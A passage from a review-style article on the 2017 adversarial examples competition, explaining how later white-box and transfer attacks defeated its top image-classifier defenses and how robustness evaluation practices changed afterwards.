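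Tramèr and colleagues also observe that defenses with ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case. The results support this only in part. The released classifier had the lowest worst-case score in the table when run alone, and two of the four networks in TSAIL's entry also had this training. Moraes improved on such a network by adding randomness, but the second-placed defense did that too and reached only 25.2 percent. The reason for the difference is unclear without a description of Moraes's noise or a test of it on other networks.

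The defense by toshi-k, ranked just above Moraes's, also built on the released classifier. It used statistics of each batch to guess whether the attacker had targeted that classifier. If it guessed yes, it averaged eight predictions on flipped and slightly shifted copies of the image, and otherwise only two. It came 23rd of 107, 33 places above the classifier alone, although toshi-k considered the approach obviously too weak to win.

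### The organizers' conclusion

Kurakin and colleagues thought the gap between average and worst-case scores might mean that a model can be accurate against most attacks and still fail if an opponent finds the right adversarial example. In the worst case, even the best defense misclassified almost half of the images. But they thought the winner's 95 percent average suggested that practical applications "may be able to achieve reasonable level of robustness" against black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see the model.

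## Later attacks on the leading defenses

In 2018, researchers published white-box attacks on the ideas behind the two top-ranked defenses, HGD and randomization, that reduced the accuracy of both to about zero. A year later, former members of the winning team showed that even attackers without access to the defenses could fool them on about four in five images.

### White-box attacks on the denoiser

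A defense can score well because few adversarial examples exist within the perturbation limit, or because the test attacks fail to find the ones that do exist. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used the term obscurity for the gap between a model's true error and the error that a particular attack $f$ reveals:

$$\text{obscurity}(m, f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(m(x'), y)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(m(f(x)), y)\big]$$

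Here $m$ is the model and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. The first term is the error under the best possible attack within ε. Researchers usually can't compute it for a large network, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it.

Uesato and colleagues first tested HGD with the kind of attack that Liao and colleagues had called "white-box", which is computed on the undefended classifier. HGD's accuracy was 75 percent at ε = 2. They then ran projected gradient descent on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, and accuracy fell to zero at the same ε.

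The attack works because of the chain rule. If $D$ is the denoiser, $F$ the classifier and $\hat{x} = D(x)$ the cleaned image, the gradient that the attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x J(F(D(x)), y) = \left(\frac{\partial D}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat{x}} J(F(\hat{x}), y)$$

An oblivious attack follows the gradient of the classifier $F$ alone, which contains no information about how the denoiser $D$ will change the perturbation. But $D$ is an ordinary neural network with no random or non-differentiable step, so standard software can compute the gradient through both networks. TSAIL's training procedure already backpropagated through the classifier into the denoiser, and an attacker only has to continue to the input image.

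Athalye and Carlini attacked the published code and weights with unmodified projected gradient descent at ε = 4. The attack reduced accuracy to zero and produced the attacker's chosen label on every image.

### White-box attacks on randomization

Random resizing and padding pose a different problem, because the gradient for one random pattern may be a poor guide to the next. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, solved it by attacking the average loss over all patterns. If $T$ is the distribution from which the defense draws its pattern $t$, then

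$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[J(F(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x J(F(t(x)), y)\big]$$

At each step, the attacker draws some random patterns, computes the gradient for each and averages the gradients. Drawing new patterns at every step keeps the perturbation from overfitting to a fixed set. Xie and colleagues had warned that such an attack might not converge.

The strongest attack that Xie and colleagues tried left a randomized Inception v3 with an accuracy of 32.8 percent on images it had originally classified correctly. The attack by Athalye and colleagues did converge, and it reduced this accuracy to 0.0 percent at a perturbation limit of about 8. All their targeted attacks also succeeded. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the defense ten times out of ten, so the result did not depend on chance.

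Uesato and colleagues reached nearly the same result at ε = 2 with an attack that used a single random pattern per step. It left about 1 percent accuracy on 1,000 randomly chosen images, compared with 36 percent for the earlier attack by Xie and colleagues, which used 21 fixed patterns.

They also attacked JPEG compression, one of the transformations in Anil Thomas's third-placed entry. Compression rounds numbers, so it has no useful gradient. The attack instead estimates one from the model's outputs, by changing all color values by a small amount δ in a random pattern $v$ of plus and minus signs and comparing the loss on both sides:

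$$g = \frac{J(x + \delta v) - J(x - \delta v)}{2\delta}\, v$$

Averaging this over many patterns gives a usable direction. An ordinary classifier behind JPEG compression had kept 15 percent accuracy at ε = 2 under an oblivious attack, and this attack reduced that accuracy to zero.

Some defenses held up under the same kind of attack. Uesato and colleagues tried their gradient-free attack on a small-image network adversarially trained with projected gradient descent. The network kept 51 percent accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 47 percent under the ordinary gradient attack, so its accuracy did not seem to come from hidden gradients.

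### Core ideas and complete entries

None of these papers reports a white-box attack on a complete contest entry. TSAIL's entry averaged four classifiers, each behind its own denoiser, while Athalye and Carlini describe one denoiser in front of a standard classifier. The randomization entry averaged 30 predictions from a classifier with ensemble adversarial training, but Athalye and colleagues attacked an ordinary Inception v3. Uesato and colleagues deliberately studied each idea separately, arguing that combining defenses would not change their main claim, that weak attacks overstate robustness. Their argument is fair, but the exact white-box accuracy of the entries remains unknown.

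The full entries would probably have failed too. An average of four differentiable networks is still differentiable, and averaging 30 random patterns brings the defense closer to the average that the attack optimizes. Ensemble adversarial training would not have helped much. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) report 1.3 percent accuracy for this defense under their strongest white-box attack, with limits up to 16.

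### The dispute over the threat model

The white-box attackers had access to the defense, which the contest withheld. Uesato and colleagues accept that this access matters. They call much of the reported progress against white-box attacks illusory but credit HGD and ensemble adversarial training with real progress against black-box attacks. They also think standardized black-box tests, such as the contest, largely drove that progress.

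Athalye and Carlini give less credit for withstanding oblivious attacks, since many earlier defenses already did so. They point out that a black-box attacker may still know what kind of defense is in place, and that only its exact parameters have to stay secret. In their experience, defenses that fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail against black-box ones. They did not test this on HGD, however, and their own attack used the published weights.

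Athalye and colleagues say a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model. The contest gave attackers none of this, apart from what some teams disclosed voluntarily. The researchers also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computation, and the contest limited attacks to an average of five seconds per image.

The dispute is about which attackers a defense has to withstand, not about the white-box numbers. Liao and colleagues had mainly claimed robustness against attackers without white-box access. White-box results can make that claim less plausible, but testing it directly requires an attack under the same restrictions.

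### Transfer attacks on the contest's own terms

Dong, Pang and colleagues ran that test in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019). Three of the four authors, Yinpeng Dong, Tianyu Pang and Jun Zhu, had been on the winning team. They computed their attacks using only four ordinary networks and relied on transfer to fool the defenses.

They started from the observation that defended and ordinary classifiers seem to rely on different regions of an image. A perturbation fitted closely to the regions that an ordinary network uses may therefore miss the ones that matter to a defended network. To make the perturbation less specific, they looked for one that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image at once. With shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction, that would take 225 gradients per step. But small shifts barely change a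 convolutional network's loss, so the gradient for a shifted image is roughly the gradient for the original. The attacker can then compute one gradient and blur it with a 15-by-15 matrix of weights $W$:

$$x_{t+1}^{adv} = x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)\big)$$

The asterisk stands for convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbors.

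They tested the attacks on the contest's 1,000 development images at ε = 16, with ten steps for the iterative attacks. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack fooled each defense. The last column gives results for the Inception ResNet v2 that Tramèr and colleagues released, with no input preprocessing added.

| Attack | HGD | Randomization | Third place | Released classifier alone |
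|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 38.6 | 32.8 | 43.9 | 32.8 |
| Momentum, smoothed | 73.3 | 68.3 | 71.4 | 69.6 |
| Resizing and padding | 57.7 | 51.7 | 63.7 | 45.9 |
| Resizing and padding, smoothed | 82.6 | 81.4 | 83.1 | 78.0 |

Smoothing the gradient roughly doubled the success rate of the momentum attack, which TSAIL had used to win both attack tracks. The strongest attack also resized and padded the image at random before computing the gradient, a technique the second-placed team had used as its defense. This attack fooled the eight tested defenses on an average of 82 percent of the images.

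This attack would probably have been allowed in 2017, since it took ten steps on four networks and TSAIL's own entry had taken ten steps on eight within the time limit. The idea was not entirely new, as toshi-k had smoothed gradients during the contest.

The last column suggests that the added steps offered little general protection. Randomization did no better against the momentum attack than the released classifier alone, and slightly worse against the strongest attack. In the final round, though, it had more than halved the success of TSAIL's non-targeted attack. TSAIL had computed that attack partly on the released classifier, which the 2019 attacks did not use. Randomization may therefore have helped mainly by disrupting perturbations made for that classifier.

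The comparison is somewhat unfair to the defenses, which stayed as they were in October 2017 while attackers had more than a year to improve. HGD depends on the attacks in its training data, and its team could have retrained the denoisers on smoothed perturbations, but the test doesn't show how well that would have worked. Still, anyone who deploys a fixed model faces the same problem, because attackers can keep working on it.

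The momentum results also differ from those of the final round. TSAIL's entry fooled HGD on 13.6 percent of images in that round, compared with 38.6 percent here, probably in part because the final round also used limits of 4, 8 and 12.

Another transfer attack reduced the accuracy of ensemble adversarial training, the basis of many top entries. Kannan and colleagues, two of whom had organized the contest, trained a classifier to give similar logits to a photograph and its adversarial version, a comparison that logit-guided HGD uses to train a denoiser. They then used the classifier as the source of a transfer attack on an Inception v3 with ensemble adversarial training. The attack lowered the best black-box accuracy reported for that defense from 66.6 percent to 47.1 percent.

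They attribute this result to the new source model's training on multi-step attacks. Earlier tests had used source models with at most one or two steps of adversarial training, and examples made on more thoroughly trained models seem to transfer better. The released classifier's low contest score partly reflected attacks by teams that had its weights. This result is informative because the attackers did not use the target's weights, although the target was a different network.

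### How evaluation changed

In the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, attackers could query each defense and see the label it returned. The rules also required a defense to always give the same answer for the same input, so it could not use new random values each time it ran, as the second-placed team's defense had in 2017.

The scoring changed as well. Instead of counting correct labels at a fixed limit, the organizers measured how large a perturbation an attacker needed. For a model $m$, with $A_5$ as the five best attacks and $\hat{s}_a$ as the adversarial image that attack $a$ finds for the original $s$, the score was

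$$\text{score}(m) = \operatorname*{median}_{s}\ \min_{a \in A_5} \|\hat{s}_a - s\|_2$$

The minimum picks the most effective attack for each image separately, so a defense could no longer gain by withstanding many weak ones.

According to Brendel and colleagues, all three top defenses used adversarial training with multi-step attacks, and none of the teams mentions a denoiser. The organizers later also ran white-box attacks on these defenses and found that they kept a small part of their advantage over the baselines. One attack team, Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, drew directly on the 2017 results. They reasoned that denoisers and random transformations both filter out fine detail, so they searched among smooth noise patterns and needed far fewer queries. This filtering may also help explain why smoothed gradients worked so well against the 2017 defenses.

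The organizers changed their view of transfer attacks less. In their report on the 2018 contest, they still wrote that ensemble adversarial training can effectively defend against current transfer attacks. By then, Dong and colleagues' strongest attack had fooled three classifiers trained this way on 78 to 85 percent of images.

In 2019, Goodfellow and Kurakin joined several of the researchers who had broken defenses in writing guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019). The group asks everyone who proposes a defense to design attacks specifically against it. They apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a system's security may depend only on a small, replaceable secret, such as a key. The method has to be public, even when the attacker can't see the model's weights. They see "no justification" for studying attackers who are unaware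 of the defense. In a 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner had used such attackers only to show how weak some defenses were, and they now discouraged others from citing it to support the practice.

The guidelines warn against testing a defense only on attacks that it saw in training, but both of the "white-box" attacks used to test HGD had also been used to generate training images for it. The guidelines also recommend taking the strongest attack for each image before averaging across images, which the contest's worst-case score did not do.

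But the guidelines also protect defenders. An attack paper should stay within the defense's stated threat model, and an attack outside it may be useful research but is "not a break of the defense". By that standard, the white-box attacks on HGD did not refute Liao and colleagues' claim about oblivious attacks. The transfer attacks of 2019 are stronger evidence against that claim, since the attacker had no access to HGD.

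### The defenses and images in current research

Researchers still use the contest's 1,000 development images, mostly to compare transfer attacks. *IDATA* (2026) calls them a standard benchmark for this purpose. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) keeps the contest's largest limit, ε = 16, and builds the momentum method into every attack it compares. It describes the images as part of ImageNet's 2012 collection, although the organizers had collected new photographs.

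Researchers also still test attacks on the old defenses. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, includes HGD among five defenses, and *IDATA* attacks the classifier that Tramèr and colleagues released in 2017. Both papers also test DiffPure, a newer defense that cleans an image by adding random noise and then removing it with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step. These are transfer tests, like those in the contest, so they don't measure how well DiffPure resists an attacker who computes gradients through the whole cleaning process.

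HGD can still do reasonably well in milder transfer tests. *MAPE* (2026), which proposes a newer defense, tests HGD on Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. HGD scores 72.4 percent on unaltered photographs and 61 to 62 percent under four types of transfer attack. The perturbation limit in these tests was 8, half of what Dong and colleagues allowed.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, from 2025, notes HGD's first place in the contest but doesn't mention that anyone broke the defense, and it cites none of the papers that did. It lists a best accuracy of 72.2 percent, which matches the winning team's own black-box result at ε = 16. It also lists projected gradient descent among the attacks that HGD covers, although that method reduced HGD's accuracy to zero. This may be a mix-up, because Liao and colleagues use "PGD", the usual abbreviation for projected gradient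 descent, for their pixel-guided denoiser.
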